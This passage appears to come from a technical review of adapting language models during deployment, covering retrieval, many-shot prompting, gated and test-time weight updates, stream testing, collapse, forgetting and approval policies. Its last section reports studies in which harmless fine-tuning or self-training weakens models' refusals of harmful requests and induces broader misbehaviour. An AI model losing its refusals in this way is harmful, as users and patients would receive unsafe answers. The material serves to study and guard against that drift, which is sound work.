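| Per-query adaptation | Transient: the system restores the base weights | Unfamiliar wording, or a pattern shown in the query | Facts missing from the query | Tests of the update rule, and proof that the reset works |
| Session adaptation | Transient | Unfamiliar style in a long task | Errors that enter early and persist | The same, plus tests of long sessions and of separation between users |
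| Continual adaptation | Unbounded cumulative: no planned end | Drift faster than any release cycle, given feedback | Errors that produce no feedback | Testing for as long as the system runs |

Gated updates rank above per-query adaptation even though they change the weights permanently, because an evaluator can test the exact weights that will answer users. Per-query and session adaptation are in the same category of the taxonomy because both end with a reset, but they need different tests because one bad input in a session can affect every later answer.

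### Retrieval and examples

*RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026) compares retrieval with weight updates on the same questions. It uses dated facts from January 2024 to October 2025, after the tested models' training data ended. Llama 3.1 8B received the new facts through either LoRA training or retrieval. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Method | Events before 2024 | One new fact | New facts from several dates | New facts from several sources | Common sense |
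|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46.0 | 11.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 45.5 |
| LoRA training | 35.1 | 71.2 | 4.1 | 10.2 | 40.3 |
| Plain retrieval | 10.8 | 80.3 | 39.9 | 17.0 | 45.4 |
| Chronos | 50.5 | 92.4 | 63.8 | 61.0 | 50.6 |

LoRA training taught the model single facts, but the model could rarely combine them and lost some of its earlier knowledge. Plain retrieval did better on new events but far worse on old ones, probably because the database held only new facts and the model relied on them even when asked about old events. Chronos, the team's own retrieval method, sorts the facts by date and also prompts the model to recall earlier events. Without that recall step, the GPT-4o version's accuracy on old events fell from 64.0% to 6.3%. Retrieval can therefore fail badly, but engineers can find and fix such a fault without changing the weights. The comparison somewhat favours retrieval,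 because the team generated questions from the same short facts that the system could look up.

Retrieval also depends on finding the right passage. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) points out that a model given the wrong passage will quote it accurately.

A system with a frozen model can also learn from its mistakes by keeping notes. In *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), an agent attempted 97 simulated banking tasks four times each and wrote a short rule after each attempt. The baseline was ordinary retrieval from about 700 policy documents. With Mistral Large as its model, the agent's success rate was 1.6 times the baseline when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times when it also received the correct actions after a failure. Another model could use the same notes, so a bank could keep them when it changed models.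 But the agent repeated the same tasks, the feedback was always correct, and the team's employer makes the memory system.

Worked examples can convey a pattern that is hard to state as a rule. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (Upasani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used Banking77, a test of sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories. Llama 3.1 8B improved as the prompt grew, then levelled off at 50 to 70 examples per category. At 70 per category, the prompt held 5,390 examples and filled the model's 128,000-token limit. Accuracy at that size was 82.3% with randomly chosen examples.

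A much shorter prompt, with only the most similar example from each of the 77 categories, did just as well, at 83.4% accuracy. With the 70 most similar examples from each category, accuracy dropped to 67.4%, which Upasani and colleagues attribute to redundant examples. Shuffling the examples changed accuracy by 2% to 3%, so even a model with frozen weights needs retesting after someone reorders its prompt.

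The benefit also depends on the task. For Llama 3.3 70B, four examples raised accuracy on FDA, an information-extraction test, from 39.7% to 86.8%, and 32 examples raised it to 89.7%. The large jump from four examples suggests they mainly showed the model what form of answer to give. On GPQA's science questions, four examples raised accuracy from 48.0% to 51.9%, but 32 examples raised it only to 48.8%. English-to-German translation gained three points on a 100-point scale, nearly all from the first four examples.

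Examples in a prompt can also interfere with one another. In *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026), which uses simple numerical tasks, examples of later tasks worsened predictions on earlier tasks, and adding more examples did not remove the effect.

### Training a new version

A gated update makes sense when a model needs to learn more than a prompt can teach it. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on CaseHOLD, a set of multiple-choice questions about court rulings. The model scored 69.0% without examples and 66.5% with a few in the prompt. It scored 77.5% after LoRA training on 1,024 correct answers, but 65.5% after training on its own answers. These figures are uncertain because the test had only 200 questions, but they suggest that the gain came from the correct answers, which a company may have to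 wait for.

Facts are harder to put into the weights. Saka trained a 27-billion-parameter model on 100 facts and then asked about them in an ordinary chat format. The model recalled 30% of them, compared with 80% when the prompt contained the fact. More careful training can do better. *PASTA* (2026) reports that training a model on paraphrased versions of new material raised accuracy on questions about that material from 0.02 to as much as 0.82.

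The tests before release also have to cover the right abilities. After Saka wrote 30 facts into Qwen3-4B, the model's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell from 86.5% to 48.5%. Many answers lacked the required marker, but under more lenient grading the score still fell from 86% to 72%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed, so a company that checked only MMLU would have missed the damage.

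### Changing the weights in use

The best evidence for per-query adaptation comes from queries that include correct answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, Akyürek and colleagues found that a model scored 7.3 percentage points higher when trained on ten examples than when only shown them. Without such answers, the benefit is narrower. Saka had ordinary models take one training step after every 128 tokens of a document while seeing only about the last 2,000 tokens. Qwen3-4B's loss when predicting the next token of a book fell by 8%, and the extra updates made processing 1.3 to 1.5 times slower.

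The same model was no better at recalling a document after updating its weights on it. In a test of finding facts in 4,000-token documents, the model scored 84% with the whole document in the prompt. With only the last part in the prompt, it scored 32% without updates and 31% after updating on the whole document. Saka concludes that the updates captured style and vocabulary. A hospital model could therefore adapt to a doctor's abbreviations and still miss an allergy recorded on the first page. The result applies to models that haven't been trained to use their own updates. Feng and colleagues trained a model to do this and improved its results on long documents.

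The simplest alternative to session adaptation is to keep the whole conversation in the prompt, where a reviewer can read it. Adaptation becomes attractive when the conversation no longer fits, but it would then have to preserve earlier details, which the updates in Saka's tests failed to do.

Fallah and colleagues report the strongest comparison in favour of continual adaptation. Qwen3-8B had to follow the rules in its instructions while another model tried to talk it into breaking them, changing tactics as Qwen improved. After training on 100 scenarios, the adapted model followed the rules in 75.2% of them. Putting examples from past scenarios in the prompt gave 24.1%, slightly below the unadapted model's 27.2%. On scenarios the model had not yet trained on, which give a fairer comparison, adaptation still led by 61.2% to 28.3%, and it also forgot less.

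This success depended on an automatic checker to score the answers, and few hospitals or banks have one for their everyday work. It also depended on the training method. Two other training algorithms reached only 43.9% and 49.0%, and training became unstable in a test with one of them when old conversations were reused for too long.

### What should decide the choice

The speed of drift matters only relative to how fast a company can release tested versions. Cursor releases one about every five hours, so drift over weeks is a weak reason to skip the tests. Adapting closely to recent data can also make a model less accurate later. In *Drift Happens* (2026), the models that fitted their training period most tightly lost accuracy fastest afterwards, while those built on a frozen pretrained component started less accurate but stayed steadier.

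A company also needs enough true outcomes. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* found that both a recently trained score and a flexible update could do worse when the new data contained too few cases. With enough correct answers, the company can compare prompting the model against training it on the company's own cases. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) offers a statistical method for choosing between them while controlling the risk of error.

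Reversible errors leave more room for experiment. A dispatcher can correct a wrong arrival time, but a doctor may not be able to undo a treatment, and resetting the weights afterwards does not help the patient.

The last two considerations can rule out changing the weights before any test. A company may have no right to train on its users' data, and Afdideh and colleagues note that logs of user behaviour can be subject to stricter privacy duties than curated data. The company may also have no access to the weights. A customer of a hosted model can usually change the prompt and the documents, but depends on the vendor for anything more. A company that fine-tunes a vendor's model may take on some of the vendor's legal duties in the European Union.

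### Three invented tasks

The table applies these questions to three imaginary systems.

| | Summarising patient records | Sorting card disputes | Predicting delivery times |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast does the work drift? | Over months, with sudden changes in guidelines | Over weeks, as new scams appear | Over hours or days |
| When do true outcomes arrive? | Sometimes never, if nobody notices an omission | Within days if staff correct the category | Within hours or days |
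| Can someone reverse an error? | Often not, once it has affected treatment | Usually, unless the customer misses a deadline | Usually, by sending a new estimate |
| May the operator train on the data? | Only under tight restrictions on health data | Under restrictions on customers' financial data | Mostly, after removing personal details |
| Who controls the weights? | A software vendor | The bank | The freight company |
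| Choice | Frozen model with the record in the prompt | Frozen model with selected examples, then monthly gated updates | Frozen model with live traffic and port data, then daily gated updates |

A patient's record already contains the information the model needs. If the record is too long for the prompt, the hospital should test how well its software selects passages from it, since training the model on the text would not reliably preserve the details. The hospital could send doctors' corrections to the vendor for a later gated update, if it is allowed to share them.

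Sorting card disputes resembles the Banking77 task, so the bank could begin with a prompt containing one well-chosen example per category. Once staff have corrected enough cases, the bank can train an adapter on their corrections and compare it with the prompt. It should not train on the model's own guesses about new scams, because those guesses are the most likely to be wrong.

Continual adaptation is easiest to justify for predicting delivery times, because outcomes arrive quickly and most errors do little harm. Even so, news of a road or port closure belongs in the prompt rather than the weights. If daily releases still lag behind current conditions, a logistics company could let a copy of the model adapt continually without showing its estimates to customers, and switch only if the copy beats the gated version on the same deliveries. The comparison should also include an ordinary forecasting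 model, since a language model has no obvious advantage at predicting a number.

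## Testing an update procedure before release

A company that deploys an adapting model releases both its base weights and an update rule, so it has to test them together. How it should do this depends on how long each weight change lasts. A hypothetical example is an 8-billion-parameter model with an adapter of about 42 million parameters, answering 10,000 queries a day.

### Why a reset makes testing easier

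A frozen model's answer to a query x is M(W₀, x), where M is the calculation that turns weights and a query into an answer. Under per-query adaptation, the answer is

F(x) = M(U(W₀, x), x)

The system changes its weights while answering, but W₀ and the update rule U stay the same, so F is a fixed function of the query. The adapted weights are temporary, like the internal values that every neural network computes and discards. An evaluator can therefore test the system much like a frozen model, by giving it a sample of realistic queries, letting it adapt to each one and scoring the answers. The evaluator doesn't need to examine each set of adapted weights. Any change to U, such as a new learning rate or number of steps, creates a different function, which needs a new test.

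To test continual adaptation, an evaluator has to sample whole streams of queries rather than individual queries. The system answers query number t with M(W_t, x_t), where the weights W_t depend on every earlier input and the order in which they arrived. If the evaluator runs 10,000 queries through the system in one stream, all the answers come from a single history. A different day's queries might have produced much worse weights, and a single run cannot show how likely that is. For session adaptation, the evaluator has to sample complete conversations or tasks.

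Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, draw the same distinction for learning algorithms in general. Suppose an algorithm A trains on n examples and produces a model f. They distinguish the model's expected loss on new cases, R(f), from the algorithm's:

R_n(A) = E[R(f)]

R_n(A) is an average over all the sets of n examples that the algorithm might have received, so estimating it generally takes many training runs on separate data. For a frozen model, what matters is R(f), which can be estimated with one held-out test set. Continual adaptation requires the harder estimate, R_n(A), with the stream as the training data.

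If a system that adapts to each query generates text or picks training examples at random, it may fail a query tomorrow that it passed today. The test still estimates the overall error rate, provided that each test query gets new random draws, as it would in service. But evaluators should run high-stakes queries several times.

The reset may also be incomplete, even after the adapter is restored, if the optimiser still holds running averages of earlier gradients or the software trains on several users' queries as one batch. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the model's answers to the same question, with the same random seed, before and after a thousand unrelated queries. Once the model is in use, the company will also need records that prove each reset took place.

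The result also applies only to queries like those in the test. This is true of a frozen model too, but in an adapting model an unusual query can also cause an unusual update.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose an evaluator runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence:

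p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is about 3/n.

| What the evaluator ran without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3,000 queries under per-query adaptation | 0.1% of queries |
| 60 of those queries, all from one group of patients | 4.9% of that group's queries |
| 10 streams under continual adaptation | 26% of streams |
| 59 streams | 5% of streams |
| 299 streams | 1% of streams |

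Even the result for 3,000 queries gives limited assurance, because an error rate of 0.1% would mean ten serious errors a day in the illustrative service. The queries also have to be independent, and 3,000 queries from 30 doctors with similar habits provide less evidence than 3,000 independent ones.

Testing streams takes far more data. Ten month-long streams contain 3 million queries in total, and even if none failed, the test would not rule out failures in about a quarter of months. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 streams without a failure, or 17.7 million queries, and a company with a year of logs has only 12 separate months.

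It is tempting to stretch those logs by resampling them or by generating artificial data. Luo and Barber prove that this cannot help much if the evaluator can only run the algorithm and observe the results. Let τ be the highest acceptable failure rate, and let α be the permitted chance of passing an algorithm that exceeds it. An algorithm with a true failure rate R then passes with a probability of at most about

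α(1 + (τ − R)/(1 − τ))^(N/n)

where N is the amount of data available and n is the amount that one run uses. With 12 months of logs, month-long streams, a limit of 10% and an α of 5%, even an update rule that never failed would pass only 18% of the time. Simply splitting the data into separate batches and counting the failures does almost as well as any other method.

The theorem is only a guide because it assumes independent examples, and the queries a hospital receives in a month are not independent. Shuffled copies of the logs are still worth running because they can expose a failure, but they cannot replace logs from new months for estimating how rare failures are. The company can generate as many artificial streams as it likes, but if none of them causes a failure, that puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for streams that the simulator would produce.

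The exception is a very stable update rule, where removing any single example hardly changes the losses. Almost every run then produces an equally good model, so testing one of them is enough. Very small update steps might make a rule this stable, but Luo and Barber point to earlier work showing that stability is hard to establish by experiment.

A more practical solution is to shorten the history. Afdideh and colleagues distinguish bounded from unbounded cumulative change, and a scheduled reset is one way to set a bound. If the illustrative service restored its base weights every night, no history would exceed 10,000 queries, and a year of logs would contain 365 histories. Testing the procedure on all of them without a failure would limit the chance of a bad day to about 0.8%, if the days were independent. That limit still allows about three bad days a year, and the model would lose what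 it learned each day.

The evaluator also has to define a bad stream before starting the test. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, measure the running risk of a sequence of adapted models as

R̄_t = (1/t) Σ_k R_k(p_k)

where p_k is the model at step k and R_k(p_k) is its expected loss on the inputs at that step, given the inputs it has already received. An average like this can hide a late failure. A model that gets 5% of queries wrong for nine days and 50% wrong on the tenth has an average error rate of only 9.5%. A company should therefore set a limit for each day as well as for the whole stream.

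### Building the test streams

The table lists some suggested streams for the illustrative service. In every test, the evaluator should also run the frozen base model on the same inputs, to separate the effect of the updates from the difficulty of the queries.

| Test | What the evaluator runs | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled order | One day's queries in 20 random orders | Results that depend on the order of arrival |
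| Grouped order | The same queries, sorted by department or customer | Damage from long runs of similar inputs |
| Repetition | One document hundreds of times, then ordinary queries | Overtraining on a repeated input |
| Abrupt drift | A new guideline or fraud pattern that appears overnight | Slow or harmful reactions to a change |
| Slow drift | The same change spread over 30 days | Errors that build up gradually |
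| Return to normal | A temporary change, then the original mix of queries | Loss of earlier skills |
| Long run | 90 days of queries without a reset | Collapse |

*Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) tests the effect of training order on a small scale. The language models trained on web text, Wikipedia articles and school mathematics in all six possible orders, with each subject given its own fixed number of training steps. Changing the order changed which subject was most at risk of being forgotten. Results for the paper's own design varied less between orders than those for the alternatives, so sensitivity to order depends partly on the model and is worth comparing before choosing one. Testing every order quickly becomes impractical as subjects are added, since ten subjects can be arranged in more than 3.6 million ways.

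Repetition matters most for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. *No Time Like the Present* (2026) points out that an agent may repeat an action or a line of reasoning, and so may train on the same text more than once within the same task.

Different kinds of change also need separate tests. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares several methods on new subject areas, outdated facts and experience that agents accumulate. Online reinforcement learning adapted best to changed facts but was sensitive to noisy rewards. If an update rule uses feedback, its test streams should therefore contain some wrong feedback.

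Evaluators should report results for successive parts of each stream. *Covariance-aware Scoring* (2026), a study of models that combine images and text, does this for each tenth of a stream. In one set of results, accuracy on pet photographs rose from 82.5% in the first tenth to 88.6% in the last, while accuracy on textures varied between about 51% and 62% with no clear trend. Evaluators also need the frozen model's score on each part, because differences in the inputs alone can cause swings of that size.

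Subgroups need the same breakdown. Most updates will come from the largest group of users, so adaptation could improve the average while making answers worse for a smaller group. If that group sends 2% of the queries, a test with 3,000 queries will include only about 60 from it. The table of limits shows that 60 answers prove little, even if none contains an error.

### Collapse in long runs

Repeated updates can leave a model almost useless. Researchers first studied this in image classifiers. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) defines model collapse in such classifiers as predicting only a few categories whatever the input. Schirmer and colleagues warn that such failures often happen silently.

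The evidence from images is mixed. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) ran three methods through 256 batches of damaged images without a reset and found no collapse. Two kinds of damage returned after 160 batches of other kinds, and on one of them TENT, the entropy method, scored 76.4%, up from 74.4% the first time. But *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that a common safeguard, which trains the model on labels from a slowly changing average of its own past weights, works on streams of the usual length and fails on longer ones.

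There is less evidence for language models. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) calls their continual adaptation largely unexplored and notes that existing test-time reinforcement learning assumes a single subject area. The most detailed experiments are by Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026), in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*. They used TTT-E2E, the design in which a model updates some of its weights as it reads, and let each model train on text it had written.

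Each run began with about 8,000 tokens from a book. The model then wrote about 105,000 tokens, taking one training step after every 1,024. At intervals, the team measured how well the model predicted human-written passages from later in the book, then restored its state so that the measurement could not affect the run. In a control run, the model also read its own text but discarded the updates.

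Keeping the updates raised the loss on human text, relative to the control, by 3.01 nats for a 125-million-parameter model, 6.00 for a 760-million-parameter model and 0.40 for a 3-billion-parameter model. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.) An increase of 3.01 nats multiplies perplexity by about 20, and an increase of 0.40 multiplies it by about 1.5. The increase was smallest for the largest model but largest for the middle one, so model size does not reliably predict it. The adapting model and the control were still close after the first 8,000 generated tokens, where an earlier evaluation of TTT-E2E had stopped, so a test of that length would have missed the problem.

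An ordinary model, Qwen3-4B, failed in the same way. Training it on its own text raised its loss by 1.23 nats at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ but caused no clear harm at 10⁻⁵. At the higher rate, the same kind of update on human text improved its predictions by 0.17 nats. That rate would therefore have passed a test that used only human text, then failed once the model began training on its own text.

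Luo and colleagues traced most of the damage to a feedback loop in which worse weights produce worse text, and training on that text makes the weights worse still. When a frozen copy of the model wrote the training text, more than 98% of the damage disappeared in the two smaller models. In the smallest model, the average update in the feedback loop lowered the loss on the text used for that update by 0.035 nats but raised the loss on the next human passage by 0.038 nats, so a falling training loss is not evidence that the model is improving.

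These experiments also provide strong evidence that the harm depends on the order of inputs. About 6% of the harm remained when the team replaced 33 of the 105 generated chunks with human text at even intervals, but about 60% remained when they grouped the same number into bursts. Shuffling tends to spread useful inputs evenly, so a test that uses only shuffled streams may make an update rule look safer than it is.

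An update procedure may fail on only some streams. In another experiment, the team measured how much training on each of 24 generated sequences raised the model's loss. Late in the sequences, the average increase was 0.75 nats but the median was 0.006, and four sequences accounted for every large increase. If one stream in six were this bad, a test with ten streams would have a 16% chance of including no bad streams. Reports should therefore give results for the worst streams as well as the average.

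The damage can also make a model fail whole tasks. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks for language-model agents, two of three runs that kept every update completed none of the 134 new tasks. Evaluators therefore need to test an update procedure with several random seeds, because a single run could miss this failure.

These results apply most directly to systems that train on their own output. A service that trains only on users' text might avoid doing so, unless users paste its answers back into their queries. Training a model on pseudo-labels, which are its own answers treated as correct, carries a related risk. *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) describes how such a model loses a reliable training signal once it starts to drift, and proposes taking the signal from a population of models.

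### Measuring what the model forgets

To measure forgetting, an evaluator gives the base model a fixed set of questions and repeats them at intervals during the stream. The set should cover abilities that the current queries do not exercise, including refusals of dangerous requests. A temporary copy of the model should answer the questions so that they do not become training data. The simplest measure is the fall in the score:

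forgetting after t updates = S(W₀) − S(W_t)

An update can change which questions a model gets wrong without changing its score. If the model fails 20 questions it used to pass and passes 20 it used to fail, its score stays the same, but a hospital would want to know about the new failures.

Fixed questions also become outdated, so the test set has to change as well. It is then hard to tell whether a new score reflects the model or the questions. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, a paper by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), address this for medical models that change in distinct versions. Let S(M|D) be the score of model M on dataset D, and let V be the latest version. Then

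learning = S(M_V|D_V) − S(M_{V−1}|D_V)

potential = S(M_{V−1}|D_{V−1}) − S(M_{V−1}|D_V)

Learning is the new model's score minus the old model's score on the same new cases. Potential is the drop in the old model's score from the old cases to the new ones. The ordinary change in score, S(M_V|D_V) − S(M_{V−1}|D_{V−1}), equals learning minus potential. For example, suppose the old model scores 90% on last quarter's cases and 84% on this quarter's, and the new model scores 89% on this quarter's. Learning is 5 points and potential is 6, so the ordinary score falls by one point even though the update helped.

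Their third measure, retention, is a weighted average of the new model's scores on all the earlier datasets:

retention = Σ_v S(M_V|D_v)·w_v

The weights w_v add up to 1 and are multiplied by e^(−0.5) for each step into the past. After twelve updates, the original dataset would account for about 0.16% of the total weight. The model could lose most of its original abilities with little effect on retention, so a company should report the score on the original set separately. Burgon and colleagues note that the rate of decay can be adjusted.

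One test of the measures used a chest X-ray classifier and repeated each experiment 25 times. When the patient population changed gradually, the classifier learned the new cases and kept its earlier performance. When the population changed faster, its performance rose unevenly, and its best score came when the new cases were easiest for the previous version. In another experiment, with every layer except the last frozen, the classifier retained what it knew but learned too little, and its performance slowly declined. A small adapter could have the same weakness, so a company should not approve an update rule on the basis of a low forgetting score alone.

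### Gated updates and losses that add up

Gated updates avoid the need to test whole streams, but a poor acceptance rule can let small losses add up. If a company accepts any version that is at most one percentage point less accurate than its predecessor, twelve updates can reduce accuracy from 90% to 78%. Comparing each version with the original instead limits the total loss to one point, apart from measurement error.

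Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied it in simulated medical classifiers after the FDA proposed letting makers change their software under an agreed plan. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients a classifier flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version was acceptable if it was better on at least one measure and no more than five points worse on the other.

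In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one version to the next. Every step looked acceptable, but both measures declined over time. In another simulation, the proposals improved at first and then alternately got worse and better. The table gives the average final sensitivity over 50 runs, and the results for specificity were almost the same.

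| Approval policy | Steady small losses | Gains, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Compare with the original | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Compare with every approved version | 0.778 | 0.799 |

Comparing each proposal only with the latest version allowed bio-creep. Comparing it only with the original prevented bio-creep but let the classifier lose improvements it had already gained. The policy that compared each proposal with every approved version and limited the number of wrong approvals did well in both simulations, though it slowed improvement somewhat. When every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the run was 0.753 under this policy and 0.771 when proposals were compared only with the latest version.

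A company has to keep old versions of the model and run them on current cases, because a score from two years ago may have come from easier cases. It should also set a minimum score that does not depend on any earlier version. If drift has reduced the original model's accuracy to 70%, a new version can beat it and still be unfit for use.

Drift is the main weakness of these policies. In a further simulation, the relative quality of the versions kept changing, so a poor version could look better for a while. Average sensitivity was 0.69 with the strict policy and 0.71 with no updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) confirms that the earlier error guarantees hold only while the data distribution stays the same, yet drift is often the reason for updating. A company whose best version changes from month to month should be cautious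 about automatic approval.

### The effect of testing again and again

Even a good acceptance rule sometimes passes an unacceptable version, and frequent releases create more opportunities for this to happen. If each unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing, and a company independently tests twelve of them in a year, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

The company can keep the total risk near 5% by allowing each test only a twelfth of it, about 0.42%, but each test then has to be larger. To show that serious errors affect fewer than 0.1% of queries, each version would need about 5,500 answers without a serious error, instead of 3,000. The strict policy that Feng, Emerson and Simon tested sets a limit on this risk. Each group of tests uses up part of the limit, and that part becomes available again after a set period. In their simulations, the target was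 at most 0.2 expected bad approvals within a window of 15 time points.

Small margins also require large tests. Suppose two versions are equally accurate overall, but on 6% of questions one is right and the other is wrong. The company would need about 3,700 questions to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the new version is less than one percentage point worse. With 200 questions, it would probably find no significant difference even if the new version were a point or two worse, so it should not treat that result as a pass.

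If every release is tested on the same questions, developers will tend to keep changes that happen to suit those questions. Burgon and colleagues warn that this can lead to overfitting. The strict approval policy avoids this by testing each proposed version only on data collected after the developer proposed it. A company could do the same and keep a separate, private set of older questions to measure forgetting.

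Automatic checks can also test each update individually. Luo and colleagues tested Settlement, a method that keeps an update only if it does not worsen the model's predictions on a separate passage of human text. In the feedback experiments, Settlement accepted 22 of 936 updates for the smallest model and 18 of 312 for the middle one, and it removed nearly all the damage. When the training text was human-written, it accepted 89 of 113 updates. In ALFWorld, Settlement checked performance on tasks instead, and the model completed 88% to 94% of the new tasks.

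However, settlement compares each candidate with the current weights, which may already be slightly worse than the original. Thousands of such checks on small passages could, in principle, let small losses add up, so the company would still need to compare the model with the original regularly. Feng, Emerson and Simon found that their policies for approving versions could not limit errors indefinitely without greatly slowing useful updates. They similarly suggest a full review by human experts every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

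## Controlling what the model learns from

A misleading question to a frozen model usually harms only the answer to that question. An adapting model may also train on the question, and under session or continual adaptation it then uses the changed weights to answer other questions. Every input is therefore training data, including pasted text such as a discharge letter or an old email. Some update rules also train on the model's own answers and on users' reactions to them.

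The operator of an adapting model has to decide both whether the model should answer an input and whether it should learn from it. A hospital assistant should answer a doctor's question about a paracetamol overdose, but the hospital may not want thousands of such exchanges to shape how the model answers everyone else. Per-query adaptation removes most of this risk, because the changed weights produce only one answer.

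### Errors that gain confidence

In majority-vote training, a model treats its own most common answer as correct, so a common error earns a reward. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derived how quickly the error can take over. If p is the probability that the model gives the majority answer, each update pushes it towards

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

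where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. The formula multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β) each time, whether the answer is right or wrong. Suppose this factor is 2, and a model gives the same wrong answer to a loading question half the time. If every update reached its target, the probability of the wrong answer would rise from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and then 97%. Real updates cover only part of the distance, but they lead to the same place as long as the majority answer stays the same.

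He and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, using a closely related reward for confidence. In 22 cases the model only became more confident in its first answer, whether right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one from right to wrong.

On a set of about 17,000 problems, majority-vote training at first worked about as well as training on the true answers. Then the model's answers increasingly agreed with one another while its accuracy fell. Different settings changed when this collapse happened, but even the most stable ones only delayed it to about 1,000 training steps.

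The number of problems also mattered. The model stayed stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems, but not with 512 or more. He and colleagues suggest that a few problems change only the model's local behaviour, and they consider test-time training on small sets safe. But a live service would soon exceed a small set. The illustrative service, with 10,000 queries a day, would receive 512 in about 74 minutes. Seeing each question only once might not keep the model stable, because it became unstable on the largest set, of 16,384 problems, even though it saw most of them only once. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) also found that collapse grows with the size of the training set, and traces collapse to different problems pushing the weights in a shared direction.

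Majority-vote training still often works. Wang and colleagues, whose work on wrong majorities was discussed earlier, tried it on 30 combinations of model and benchmark and reported each run's final result rather than its best. Accuracy rose in 23 combinations and fell in four, and the model collapsed in the other three. In the worst fall, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model dropped from 39.5% to 10.9% on one mathematics test, although the same model rose from 50.7% to 62.3% on another. Because success on one kind of mathematics may not carry over to another, a company should not expect it to carry over to medicine.

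In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence that wrong pseudo-labels cause the collapse. Training stayed stable when they left out every question on which the majority was wrong.

Unsuitable training data can also weaken a model's reasoning. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on competition mathematics by majority vote, and its accuracy reached 37.7%. When the training data also contained harmful requests, accuracy reached only 29.6% to 35.5%. The training also tended to amplify the model's existing response to those requests, so a model that mostly refused them refused more often.

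To detect these errors, an operator needs a sample of recent questions with answers from outside the model, and must keep that sample out of the training data. The operator cannot detect them by monitoring the votes, because agreement rises as accuracy falls.

### Losing refusals to harmless data

Fine-tuning, which trains a released model further on examples of a particular task, can weaken the model's refusals even when every example is harmless. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B complied with more harmful requests after training on school mathematics, the sentiment of short texts, or code. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B after training a LoRA adapter on school mathematics alone, though harmful training data did more damage. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that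 100 harmless examples can be enough to degrade safety severely.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports results for questions in ten high-risk medical categories. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 26.9% of the questions, up from 20.7%, and the share of answers that were harmful and specific enough to act on rose from 18.6% to 23.9%. A medical version of Llama 3.1 8B became only slightly less safe, with rates of 4.8% and 4.0%, so the training method matters as well as the subject. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) similarly found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. UltraMedical's models became safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe.

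*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes that harmless training disrupts an output-side mechanism that routes harmful requests to a refusal. This would explain why models lose refusals so easily and why developers can often restore them.

All these results apply directly to gated updates, which are a form of fine-tuning, but they are weaker evidence about small updates during use. Fine-tuning usually makes several passes over pairs of requests and compliant answers. An update rule such as TLM takes one step on the request alone, so it never trains the model on a compliant answer.

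The few direct measurements are fairly reassuring. Khattar and colleagues ran 250 steps of majority-vote training on ordinary mathematics, and the Qwen model's rate of harmful answers, 22% beforehand, stayed between 21% and 25%. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave four chat models eleven small updates each on harmless text, and the rate of harmful answers stayed within eight percentage points of the frozen models' rate. But an eight-point difference would matter in a hospital, and both tests used far fewer updates than a continually adapting service might make in a month.

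A model that trains on its own mistaken advice about doses or loans could start to misbehave in general, as well as become less accurate on those subjects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes research on six models in which bad medical advice and risky financial advice were among the training topics that caused the most general misbehavior.

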